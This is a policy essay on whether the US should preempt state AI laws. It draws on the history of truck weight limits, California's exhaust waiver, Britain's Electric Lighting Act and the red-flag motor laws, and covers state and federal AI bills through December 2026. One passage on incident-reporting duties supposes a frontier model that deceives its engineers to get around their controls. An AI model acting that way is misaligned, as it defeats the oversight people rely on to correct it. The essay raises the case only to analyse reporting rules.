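The Cato Institute published an article that treats pressure and lawsuits from railroads as the main force behind state truck and bus regulation between 1914 and 1931. In 1971 Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, tested the influence of railroads and other interests statistically. He took each state's weight limit in 1932–33 and estimated

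limit = a + b × farm trucks + c × rail haul + d × good roads

*Farm trucks* is the number of trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers. It stands for farmers' interest in heavy loads. *Rail haul* is the average distance in miles that railroads in the state carried freight. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railroads with long hauls had less reason to oppose them. *Good roads* is the percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface. It stands for the public's interest in roads that heavy trucks would not ruin.

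| Change | Limit for four-wheel trucks | Limit for six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 workers | +3,360 lb | +4,370 lb |
| 100 miles longer rail haul | +2,870 lb | +7,880 lb |
| 10 percentage points more good roads | +2,640 lb | +2,530 lb |
| Share of variation explained | 50% | 24% |

All six effects are in the direction Stigler expected. He called all three influences statistically significant, but the effect of good roads on the six-wheel limit was not, because the estimate was only 1.15 times its standard error.

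These results fit regulatory capture, though they do not prove it. Long rail hauls were typical of big, thinly settled western states, which might have allowed heavier trucks because their roads were empty. Farmers may also have bought more trucks where the law allowed heavier loads. The importance of road quality suggests that legislators were partly trying to protect roads, as they said they were. Peltzman notes in Chicago Booth Review that Stigler later accepted that regulators serve more groups than the industry they regulate.

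### Buck, Barnwell and Bibb

Truckers and bus operators also sued under the dormant Commerce Clause, with mixed results. Washington State refused Buck a certificate to run a passenger and express service between Seattle and Portland, Oregon, because railroads and other bus lines already served the route. In *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), Justice Brandeis held for the U.S. Supreme Court that the state could, for safety or upkeep, regulate how people used its highways, but that the purpose of this refusal was "the prohibition of competition".

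The ruling left nobody in control of who could carry goods or passengers for hire across state lines, much as the Attleboro case did for wholesale electricity two years later. Congress filled the gap with the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which required new interstate carriers to show that "public convenience or necessity" required their service. This was essentially the test the Court had stopped Washington State from applying. Taylor and colleagues found that the act had reduced competition and raised interstate trucking rates, in many cases to about the level of rail rates. Stigler noted that freight carried by federally licensed trucking companies grew immensely over the next three decades while the number of companies fell steadily, despite more than 5,000 applications for new certificates a year. The act gave truckers one set of rules in place of many, but it restricted entry more effectively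 than the states had.

South Carolina's limit reached the Supreme Court in *South Carolina State Highway Department v. Barnwell Brothers* (1938). The law limited trucks to a width of 90 inches and a loaded weight of 20,000 pounds, when the normal width was 96 inches. The trial court had found that enforcement would make it practically impossible for much interstate truck traffic to use the state's roads. The Supreme Court upheld the law, calling the use of state highways a subject "so peculiarly of local concern" that the legislature could choose among reasonable ways to protect its roads unless Congress acted. Barnwell Brothers and the other truckers asked for a rehearing, complaining that the decision gave the Commerce Clause no force against such limits until Congress legislated.

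South Carolina repealed the limit within eleven weeks of winning the case. Taylor and colleagues credit producers inside the state, who had realised what the law could cost them. Local growers and mills wanted the law changed because they needed trucks to reach their markets, and they had the votes to change it. Opponents outside the state, including Florida, which had joined the losing side in court, had no vote there.

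In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with truckers and struck down an Illinois rule on mudguards. Illinois required curved mudguards that followed the shape of the wheel, while Arkansas required straight ones, which at least 45 states allowed. The curved guards cost $30 or more per vehicle, or between $4,500 and $45,840 for each company in the case. The companies could probably have absorbed that cost, but a truck going from Illinois to Arkansas would have had to change mudguards on the way. Trucking companies also passed trailers to one another, so even a company that never entered Illinois might have needed the curved type.

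Illinois argued that its mudguard reduced the debris thrown at other drivers, but the trial court had found no safety advantage. The justices struck down the rule but described such cases as "few in number". Together with *Barnwell*, the decision let a state impose high costs on interstate trucks if its rule was plausibly linked to safety or roads, but not if the rule conflicted with other states' rules and had no demonstrable benefit. Truckers could not rely on courts to strike down a rule just because it differed from other states' rules, and each challenge took years.

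### From wartime limits to the 1982 act

In 1941 the Interstate Commerce Commission reported "wide and inconsistent variations" in truck limits and recommended federal action only where a state's law unreasonably obstructed trade. Low limits were delaying wartime defence shipments, so in May 1942 a federal committee asked governors to let through any truck that met a common standard, which included a limit of 40,000 pounds for a tractor and trailer. Half the states had already approved the standard, and most of the others agreed to it without a federal statute.

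The agreement was only for the war. By 1957, the USDA found that no two neighbours among 19 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia had identical size and weight laws. Rules on safety equipment, however, no longer hindered truckers.

Congress set its first weight limits in 1956, when it agreed to pay 90 percent of the cost of the interstate highways. A truck on those roads could weigh no more than 73,280 pounds, unless the state had already allowed more. The limit was meant to protect the pavement, and a state could still set a lower one. When Congress raised the limit to 80,000 pounds in 1974, six neighbouring states in the Mississippi Valley refused to raise theirs. Three of them, Arkansas, Illinois and Missouri, were still refusing in 1981, according to Eicher, a federal highway official.

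These "barrier states" lay across the main routes between the coasts. A truck that weighs 30,000 pounds empty can carry 50,000 pounds under the higher limit and 43,280 under the lower one, so a shipper of heavy goods would have had to either take a long detour or make about 16 percent more trips to move the same freight.

The barrier states had reason to refuse the higher limits. Engineers usually estimate that road wear rises with about the fourth power of the weight on an axle. The 1974 law also raised the single-axle limit from 18,000 to 20,000 pounds, and since (20,000 ÷ 18,000)⁴ is about 1.52, an axle at the new limit did about 50 percent more damage. Much of the extra traffic would only have passed through these states, leaving them with repairs and little of the benefit.

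The best-known estimate, in the Transportation Research Board's *State Laws and Regulations on Truck Size and Weight* (1979), is that these differences cost $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion a year, along with 400 million to 875 million gallons of fuel. Consultants mapped the flow of freight between states and simulated moving it with the most efficient trucks. They estimated that strengthening roads for those trucks would have a one-time cost of about $2 billion.

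The figure overstates the cost of the differences themselves. The consultants' proposal allowed pairs of 40-foot trailers and sets of three 28-foot trailers on every controlled-access highway in the country, which many states did not permit. Much of the saving would therefore have come from bigger trucks. A uniform limit of 73,280 pounds would have raised costs in the states that allowed more. The $2 billion for roads also left out later repairs, which the consultants expected to be small. Even at the top of the range, the cost of differing laws was about a tenth of one percent of national output in 1979, which was a large sum to truckers but too small to slow the whole economy much.

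The Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982 ended the barrier by making the federal weight limit a minimum as well as a maximum. Every state had to allow trucks of up to 80,000 pounds on its interstate highways. States also had to accept 48-foot trailers and pairs of 28-foot trailers on those highways and other designated main routes. The same act raised fuel taxes by five cents a gallon and increased the tax on heavy trucks, which helped to pay for the damage.

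The new rules came almost seventy years after the first state limits, and they still did not make trucking uniform. States kept control of most other roads, and many could issue permits for heavier loads under exceptions dating from 1956. Some routinely let trucks of more than 110,000 pounds use the interstates. The Federal Highway Administration notes that there is still no federal height limit.

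### Two standards for car exhaust

Congress handled exhaust differently. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own emission limits for new cars, but it let the federal government waive the ban for any state that had adopted limits before March 30, 1966, and only California had. California had to show that it needed stricter rules to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", which in practice meant the smog over Los Angeles.

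Fu and Phillips-Robins think it helped that Congress acted before state policies were deeply entrenched. With trucks, Congress waited. By 1956 every state had its own limits, and Congress had to exempt the higher ones to avoid rolling them back.

In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, as long as they copied them exactly. This kept n in the patchwork formula at two or below, whatever the legislatures did. California could try stricter limits on roughly a tenth of the country's new cars, and federal regulators could see whether manufacturers met them before deciding whether to adopt them nationally.

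The drawback is that California has more influence over car design than any other state, and more still when other states copy it. Carmakers complained about this in 1967, and Thierer makes the same complaint about AI. The waiver also depends on federal consent. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled several of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California and other states sued the same day.

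## Britain's national laws on electric light and motor vehicles

Parliament set national rules for engines on the road in 1861, a generation before the first petrol car, and for electric light in 1882, when Britain had only a few public power stations. Britain then fell behind the United States in both technologies, and writers often blame the laws. The electricity law did harm, but a stock-market crash and cheap gas probably did more. The motor laws held back British carmakers for a few years in the 1890s but had no lasting effect on vehicle ownership, since by 1913 Britain had more vehicles per head than France or Germany.

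### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

Before the Electric Lighting Act, a company that wanted to dig up streets for its cables needed its own Act of Parliament. Lord Sudeley, who introduced the government's electricity bill in the House of Lords in August 1882, said this could cost £10,000 or £20,000 (Hansard). The new law let a company apply instead to the Board of Trade, the commerce ministry, for a licence or a provisional order. A licence lasted seven years and required the local authority's consent. A provisional order could last longer and required only notice to the local authority, but Parliament had to confirm it.

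Local authorities could also apply for orders themselves and could buy out a private supplier after 21 years. The price was the second-hand value of the equipment, with nothing for future profits, which critics called a scrap-metal price.

Ministers wanted to avoid repeating Parliament's mistake of giving gas and water companies monopolies on generous terms, which towns had paid for ever since. Joseph Chamberlain, who ran the Board of Trade, had dealt with a gas monopoly as mayor of Birmingham. His bill originally let towns buy out the electric companies after only 15 years. Lord Salisbury objected that the companies would bear every loss, while the town would "sweep up all the benefits" if they succeeded. The Lord Chancellor replied that one company alone was ready to make 95 applications.

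The Lords raised the term to 21 years. According to Hansard, Chamberlain accepted this in the Commons because companies now seemed likely to spend hundreds of thousands of pounds on a single system. But he made 21 years a maximum, so a town and a company could still agree on a shorter term.

How much did the clause matter to an investor? Suppose a system costs £100,000, investors want 6 percent, and the town will pay £20,000 for the equipment after n years. The yearly profit P that the company needs, before any allowance for the lost capital, satisfies

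100,000 = P × (1 − 1.06^(−n)) / 0.06 + 20,000 × 1.06^(−n)

The company would need to earn about £8,000 a year if the town could buy it out after 21 years, about £6,450 if the term were 42 years, and £6,000 if there were no buyout. The sums are invented, but they suggest that the original clause was a real burden and that doubling the term removed most of it. The historian Leslie Hannah has argued that 21 years was too far off to worry most investors. That is more plausible for a company's first power station than for its later ones. If the same company spent another £100,000 after 15 years, it would need to earn about £13,200 a year on that money, even if the town paid half price for the newer equipment.

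By early 1888 the Board of Trade had granted companies 59 provisional orders and five licences, and local authorities 15 orders and two licences. According to Hansard, a peer told the Lords that the Board's president knew of no case in which anyone had used them. The companies already had permission to build, so a local veto cannot explain why they didn't. Either the purchase clause put investors off, or the money had run out, or the companies expected too few customers.

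### The Brush crash

Funding for British electrical companies did run out. In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) tracked the companies' share issues through the stock-exchange yearbooks and trade papers that investors read at the time. The table shows the amounts raised in thousands of pounds. After 1882, the last two columns count only companies launched since that year, so they do not add up to the total.

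| Year | All electrical companies | New electricity suppliers | New equipment makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 518 | 0 | 518 |
| 1881 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 1882 | 2,157 | 1,190 | 967 |
| 1883 | 171 | 50 | 34 |
| 1884 | 192 | 1 | 45 |
| 1885 | 152 | 15 | 35 |
| 1886 | 91 | 60 | 6 |
| 1887 | 635 | 561 | 28 |
| 1888 | 745 | 434 | 311 |

About half of the £2.2 million raised in 1882 went to Anglo-American Brush and the companies that had bought rights to its equipment. Anglo-American Brush owned the rights outside North America to the arc lamps of the American inventor Charles Brush, which were bright enough for streets and railway stations. The group had raised £1.2 million by the end of 1882, while Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886.

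In August 1882 the directors paid out the licensees' cash as a 100 percent dividend, with bonuses for themselves, instead of spending it on better equipment. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans that they had never disclosed. Most investors had paid only part of the price of each share and were legally bound to pay the rest on request. The directors owed nothing because their shares were fully paid.

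Share prices collapsed across the industry. Shares in the most active licensee, Robert Hammond's company, fell from £12 in June to £3 at the end of the year. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensees had closed, and their shareholders had recovered less than a tenth of their money. Hammond had lit several towns on the south coast and was arguably the country's most capable electrical engineer, but he could no longer raise money.

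The industry also lost William Siemens, who had just finished an electric railway in Ireland when he died in November 1883. His brother Werner, in Berlin, had the family's London firm concentrate on telegraph cables.

Kennedy and Delargy conclude that the Act inhibited investment but that the crash was the main cause of the delay. The timing does not show which mattered more, because the Act became law in the same month as the Brush dividend. Two other facts support their conclusion. Investors put in the £2.2 million in the year Parliament debated the bill, which at first had a harsher purchase clause. Equipment makers, which the Act did not regulate, could not raise money after 1882 either. The second fact is weaker evidence, because equipment makers sell to electricity suppliers and would have suffered from any law that kept suppliers from building.

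The best evidence that the Act held back electric supply is that investment revived as Parliament moved to relax it. New suppliers raised £60,000 in 1886 and £561,000 in 1887, when the Lords passed a bill to relax the purchase clause. In 1888 Parliament extended the term from 21 to 42 years and let companies receive the value of a working system. Kennedy and Delargy say that many of the new suppliers had been waiting for this change. However, memories of the crash had also had five years to fade, and the government's spokesman in the 1888 debate was not sure that the 21-year limit was to blame. He thought the companies might have been unable to match the price of gas.

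### Ways round the Act

Some companies did not wait for permission. Because the Act gave local authorities power over streets, two engineers in Liverpool began hanging cables from roof to roof in 1883. Their company supplied hotels, theatres and homes without asking the city. It grew every year from 1887, and the city bought it in 1896 for £405,000.

In Brighton, the town council obtained an order in 1883 but refused to use it, while a private company supplied electricity without one. When the Board of Trade threatened to cancel the council's order, the council opened a rival power station. The company sold out to the council in 1894, having earned its investors just 2.7 percent a year.

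Kennedy and Delargy calculated the returns of 17 electricity suppliers that local authorities later bought. The average return, weighted by the money invested, was 11.1 percent a year. Only one town forced a sale. They infer that the fears of the early 1880s were badly misguided.

That inference goes too far. Twelve of the 17 companies started after the 1888 reform, so their investors never faced the original terms. The four that certainly started earlier began outside the Act, and they earned a weighted average of about 8.8 percent, most of it from Liverpool. The calculation also leaves out companies that the Act kept from starting. It shows that towns generally paid fair prices once the law let them, and it suggests that a bolder investor in 1883 could have done well. But it cannot establish what investors could reasonably expect at the time, when the law set a scrap-metal price.

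### Cheap gas

Electric light also had to compete with gas, which was much cheaper in Britain. Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993) puts the average British price in 1883 at about 64 cents per thousand cubic feet, while New Yorkers paid $2.25. By one count, Britain had 25 central power stations in 1889. The United States, with less than twice Britain's population, had nearly 2,000 in 1891.

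Cheaper coal and labour explain only 21 cents of the gap in gas prices between London and New York. New York's gas companies earned about 99 cents of profit on every thousand cubic feet. British companies averaged 27 cents, partly because Parliament let them raise their dividends above 10 percent only if they cut their prices. If Shiman's figures are right, Britain's good regulation of gas made it harder for electric light to get started.

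Price does not fully explain why Britain and America differed, because most American cities paid 5 to 40 percent more for electric light than gas would have cost. By 1885 New York was paying three times the cost of gas to light its central streets. British cities tested arc lamps in 1882 and mostly went back to gas. In Chelsea, in London, the electric bid was double the gas bid. Shiman thinks British councils cared more about cost and American councils more about bright streets. He adds that American councils were worse at working out the cost and more open to bribery.

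### Did one national act spread one mistake?

Kennedy and Delargy also argue, contrary to the patchwork argument, that local regulation had an advantage. The United States and Germany left the regulation of electricity to local authorities, they say, so places could try different systems and copy the ones that worked. Britain's Act applied nationwide, so its flaws affected the whole country.

The Act left most decisions to local authorities, and British towns took different courses. Brighton's council delayed acting on its order, while prominent citizens in Eastbourne and Hastings bought Hammond's installations and started a public supply.

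But no British town could offer a company a franchise longer than 21 years, while some American franchises ran for 50. Even a council that badly wanted electric light could not try a longer franchise and show other towns the results. Companies asked Chamberlain for 42 years in November 1884, and every town had to wait until Parliament acted in 1888. Kennedy and Delargy are right on this point. A rival bill in April 1888 would have left more to local bargaining, with companies paying rent for the streets. Hansard records a proposed rate of £20 a mile for each trench.

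The local veto is unlikely to have caused the slump, because orders revived after the veto was strengthened. Under the 1882 Act the Board of Trade could overrule a local authority, and in 1883 it granted an order against the wishes of the one in Westminster, according to Hansard. The first section of the 1888 reform required the local authority's consent to every order unless the Board dispensed with it, although Kennedy and Delargy describe the reform as reducing local obstruction. In 1890 the Board told Parliament that it would hold an inquiry into a refusal only in exceptional circumstances, Hansard reports. The number of orders rose from none in 1888 to 74 in 1890.

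Kennedy and Delargy also blame local control for the later fragmentation of electricity supply. Once a city owned its supply, as Liverpool did from 1896, service stopped at the city boundary, although alternating current could by then serve a whole region cheaply. In Newcastle, related families with interests in both industry and local politics built a regional system, but few other places did. This criticism of fragmented local supply fits badly with praise for local experiments.

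National rules made the problem worse. In 1889 a Board of Trade inquiry restricted the engineer Sebastian de Ferranti's plan to supply much of London from one large station. An Act of 1899 barred suppliers from merging or selling outside their own areas, and Parliament did not loosen these restrictions until 1909. National law left Britain with hundreds of small local systems, which were joined up only under another national law that created a grid in 1926.

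### A person walking ahead

The motor laws are a simpler case of rules that outlived their purpose. Parliament wrote the Locomotive Act of 1861 for steam engines that hauled loads and pulled ploughs, and limited them to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. The Act of 1865 cut these limits to 4 and 2. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses.

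These engines could weigh 14 tons and fill a country lane, so there was some reason for the rules. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag requirement and let the walker stay only 20 yards ahead. It also let counties make by-laws and charge up to £10 a year for a licence. Some counties kept the flag, so the rules varied somewhat from county to county even under the national law.

The case that the Acts delayed British motoring is strongest for the years around 1890. By then the German engineers Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler had built light petrol engines, and two French firms, Panhard et Levassor and Peugeot, were beginning to sell cars that used Daimler's design. French makers tested and advertised their cars on the open road, whereas in England the Acts required a person to walk ahead of each car. In 1895 Émile Levassor drove from Paris to Bordeaux and back, more than 700 miles, at an average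 of about 15 miles an hour.

That October, police in Farnham, in southern England, stopped a small petrol car. Its builder, John Henry Knight, and his driver were each fined half a crown plus costs for using a locomotive without a licence. The fine was small, but a manufacturer could hardly sell cars to customers who faced one on every trip. The Daimler Motor Company, which became one of Britain's first large carmakers, started in 1896 by buying the British rights to German patents.

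There is also a case that the Acts delayed little. Nobody could buy a practical car in 1865 or 1875, so the Acts could have kept petrol cars off British roads only from about 1890 until November 1896, when Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons. Few people in any country owned a car in those years, including in the United States, which had no such national law. Enforcement was also uneven. In July 1895 Evelyn Ellis drove a French-built car from Southampton to Malvern without interference, then drove around England hoping to be prosecuted.

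One objection to this defence is that, without the 1865 Act, British engineers might have built light steam carriages in the 1870s, and the technology might have been ready sooner. Steam coaches had carried passengers in the 1830s. But Amédée Bollée built steam carriages from 1873 in France, where no red flag was required, and found few buyers. The Act's most likely harm to Britain was giving French and German manufacturers a head start of about five years.

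British buyers soon caught up with the rest of Europe, so any lasting effect of the Acts was on manufacturing. British carmakers still trailed the French in 1913, when, by the figures usually cited, French factories made about 45,000 cars and British ones 34,000.

After 1896 British drivers had the single set of national rules that American motorists were asking Congress for. Light cars could legally travel at 14 miles an hour, a limit that regulations soon cut to 12. The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the limit to 20 and created a registration and a driving licence valid throughout the country. With those two documents a Londoner could drive to Edinburgh in 1909, when a New Yorker needed five registrations and licences to drive to Philadelphia.

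Britain nevertheless stayed far behind the United States in car ownership, because uniform paperwork did not make up for lower incomes and more expensive cars. A national law could also raise the cost of motoring everywhere at once. From 1921 owners paid a yearly tax of £1 per horsepower, under a formula that penalised wide cylinders. The tax was about £23 a year on a Ford Model T and £8 on a small British Austin Seven.

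### Few countries, many causes

Shiman lists seven of historians' explanations for Britain's slow start in electric lighting: the Brush crash, cheap gas, a weak economy, a lack of enterprise, badly organised manufacturers, trouble obtaining foreign patents, and the 1882 Act. Siemens's death is an eighth possible explanation. Kennedy and Delargy compare Britain with two other countries, so any one or several of the eight could account for the difference.

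Adding a country to the comparison can also change the answer. Kennedy and Delargy treat Germany as a success, which it was in the 1880s, but Ristuccia and Solomou estimate that by the interwar years German factories trailed American ones in their use of electricity about as much as British factories did. Germany fell behind the United States despite the local freedom its federal system allowed.

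Differences within Britain are better evidence, because towns under the same Act had different gas prices, owners and councils. In the 1888 debate one peer warned that a council with its own gasworks might resist competition from electric light. Councils then sold about a third of the country's gas. If towns with municipal gasworks adopted electric light more slowly than similar towns without them, local interests would be partly to blame, and a longer purchase term would not have removed that obstacle. Neither Shiman nor Kennedy and Delargy group the towns this way.

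## What the two cases imply for state and federal AI oversight

The history of electricity and cars supports a federal rule most clearly where state rules conflict or where one state can push costs onto people in other states. It gives little support for overriding state laws before Congress has a rule to replace them. The AI laws that states had passed by December 2026 seldom conflicted, although some pending bills could change that.

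### State laws and federal proposals in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois passed a law in 2026 that adds outside audits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the three states' transparency rules "substantially identical".

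The state laws are similar partly because stricter bills failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the modest bills, which matched what companies already did, became law. The next round of laws may differ more. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

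Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, the AI Act, which required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court ruled and before the act took effect, the governor signed a replacement based on notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the compliance date for the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold because of xAI's suit.

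President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". The order relies on lawsuits and funding because a president cannot repeal a state statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's. Colorado had already repealed the rule that the proposal singled out, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

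Congress has considered several overrides, which differ mainly in how much state law they would remove and what they would put in its place.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years, later cut to five | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors |
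| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, plus emergency orders to suspend a model |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the bill | As in the FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some state laws, in wording the company has promised to rewrite | Unlicensed evaluators, and court orders to block a model |

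Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act, released as a draft in June, and the narrower FRONTIER Act, a July bill. The June draft exempted laws on the use of AI, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock thinks courts would also have struck down Colorado's new law. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the first draft, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

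The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic, a leading frontier AI developer, told Congress in June not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. In October Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that it left out some of what the company wanted in law, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

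Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee, and the bill will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. A new bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants state laws overridden. Trahan's revision would leave stricter state laws in place, so the two sides still disagree about whether federal law should override them.

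### What state AI laws have cost so far

It is too early to measure how much the main state laws have slowed AI. California's frontier law is less than a year old, and New York's and Colorado's have not taken effect. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, called concerns about state overregulation "speculative" because the laws then in force placed no significant burden on companies. This was a legal researcher's interpretation of the statutes from before California's frontier law took effect.

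Share prices do not show the effect of state AI laws. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms. Investors may have feared tighter regulation, but the election changed the outlook for federal policy on many subjects, and no evidence links the fall to a state AI law.

Comparing compliance costs with company size gives a rough idea of the burden. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier starts with developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, or about $333 million a year. If each state's reporting and audit duties cost a company at that threshold $500,000 a year, three states would cost it $1.5 million, less than half a percent of its annual development spending, and fifty states with separate rules would cost $25 million, or 7.5 percent. The $500,000 is invented, and similar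 rules would cost less because a company could reuse most of its work. Still, the patchwork argument is much stronger against fifty state laws than against three.

Rules on the use of AI fall on ordinary employers, landlords and clinics as well as on developers. A fixed cost that a frontier developer would hardly notice could matter to a firm with thirty employees, which might stop using the software. Researchers should look for this kind of slower adoption, and could do so by comparing employers on either side of Colorado's border before and after January 2027.

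The same comparison between states would not work for laws on frontier models. If California's reporting duty delayed a new model by a month, people in Texas would wait the extra month too, so comparing the two states would show no difference. The best available comparison would be with developers in other countries, which would have all the problems of comparing Britain with the United States.

### How far electricity and cars resemble AI

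A developer trains a model once and serves it everywhere. In their Carnegie Endowment study of past technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the resulting market as having high fixed costs and a fairly uniform product. Early power companies usually answered to a single regulator, so the studies of state commissions cannot show what happens when one firm answers to many.

Truck weight limits are a closer parallel to AI regulation. The lowest limit on a route determined how much a truck could carry for the whole trip, and one state's rule on how to train a model could similarly determine its design for the entire country. A reporting rule does not have this effect, because filing a document in California does not change the model that people use in Texas. The objection that AI is not local is therefore strong against state rules on training but weak against state disclosure rules.

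#### Prices and entry

State commissions set the prices that electric monopolies charged and kept rivals out of their territory, while the main frontier AI laws do neither. So even if Lyon and Wilson are right that commissions left the average state with far fewer power stations than city regulation would have, their estimate is a poor guide to the effect of California's law. Car registration, which seems to have put off few buyers, is a better guide.

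A federal law could bring back control over entry. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the independent auditors that the very largest developers would have to hire. A small group of licensed auditors could charge high fees or become too friendly with their clients. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office includes a yearly report to Congress on whether auditors are still independent of the industry. This precaution is reasonable but weak, because a report would not add new auditors to the market.

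#### Speed

AI changes much faster than power stations did. Bullock pointed out in November 2025 that three years earlier nobody outside OpenAI could use ChatGPT, and he suggested two years as a better limit for any override. Parliament took six years to relax its Electric Lighting Act, and Congress took eight to fill the gap left by the Attleboro case. Delays that long would now span several generations of models.

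When a technology changes quickly, a bad rule does more harm at either level of government, but a bad national rule also leaves no state with a different rule to learn from. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the summary, the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it, and states might not be free to fill the gap. Colorado was able to replace its own law in two years, though a hostile lawsuit sped up the change.

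#### Harm across borders

Most people hurt by a bad driver or faulty wiring lived in the state that wrote the rules. An AI model that helped somebody attack a power grid or make a biological weapon could hurt people anywhere. A state gets only part of the benefit of preventing such a disaster, so it may regulate too little. Out-of-state companies and customers bear part of the cost of its rules, so it may also regulate too much.

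States also lack staff. Bullock notes that the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, and that the companies pay their own auditors, who will be tempted to compete by being lenient. He also writes that xAI can comply with California's law with a short, general safety framework. State electricity commissions had a similar weakness when they accepted the power companies' inflated estimates of the cost of rural lines.

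### A duty to report safety incidents

Suppose a frontier developer finds that one of its models has deceived its engineers to get around their controls, in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe. California gives the company 15 days to report this, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will give it 72 hours.

The activity crosses state lines, since the company may have trained the model in one state and sold it in all fifty. But the company can obey both laws by reporting to both states within the shorter deadline, much as a motorist could keep to the lowest speed limit. The second report takes some staff time but doesn't require changing the model. The laws would conflict only if one state required the company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

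No federal statute yet requires such a report. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would go to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could choose to receive copies and help enforce the requirement. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a similar bargain over food labels, in which Congress set strict national rules that states could enforce but not change.

The reporting duty is therefore a good candidate for a federal rule, mainly because the harm is national and a replacement has already been drafted. A federal rule would save little paperwork. Removing the state duties before it is in place would be a mistake, because no government would then be entitled to the report, much as no government could set Attleboro's price after 1927.

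A simpler option is for states to accept compliance with one another's equivalent reporting rules. One report could then satisfy all of them, just as one license plate eventually became valid in every state. California's law already lets its emergency services office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own.

### A rule on hiring software

An employer's software scores job applicants, and the employer interviews those with the highest scores. New York City has required an independent audit of such tools since 2023. For each group of applicants the auditor calculates

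impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software, but the city sets no passing score. Illinois bans the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers, Texas bans only intentional discrimination, and Colorado's new law relies on notice.

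Hiring is only partly interstate. A company may sell hiring software nationally, but the employer using it is usually filling a job in one place, under that place's employment law. Remote work makes it less clear which place's law applies, and a firm recruiting across the country could owe applicants several different notices.

A firm can still meet all of these rules at once by giving everybody the fullest notice, auditing the tool every year and avoiding both kinds of discrimination. A conflict would arise if a state required employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, which the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids. The federal law would then prevail. None of the rules just described requires such adjustments.

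Federal law has banned job discrimination since 1964 and mostly lets states add their own protections, but it does not require an audit or a notice for hiring software. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results alone, which makes the state rules harder to replace.

A shared audit, modeled on the Underwriters Laboratories label, is the better remedy for small employers. If states agreed on what an audit must measure, a software company could pay for one audit that covers all its customers.

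| Test | Incident report | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activity cross state lines? | Yes, almost entirely | Partly; the job is usually local |
| Can a firm meet all the rules at once? | Yes, by using the shortest deadline | Yes so far, at a higher cost to small employers |
| Is there a federal rule to replace the state one? | Only in draft | For discrimination itself, but not for audits or notices |
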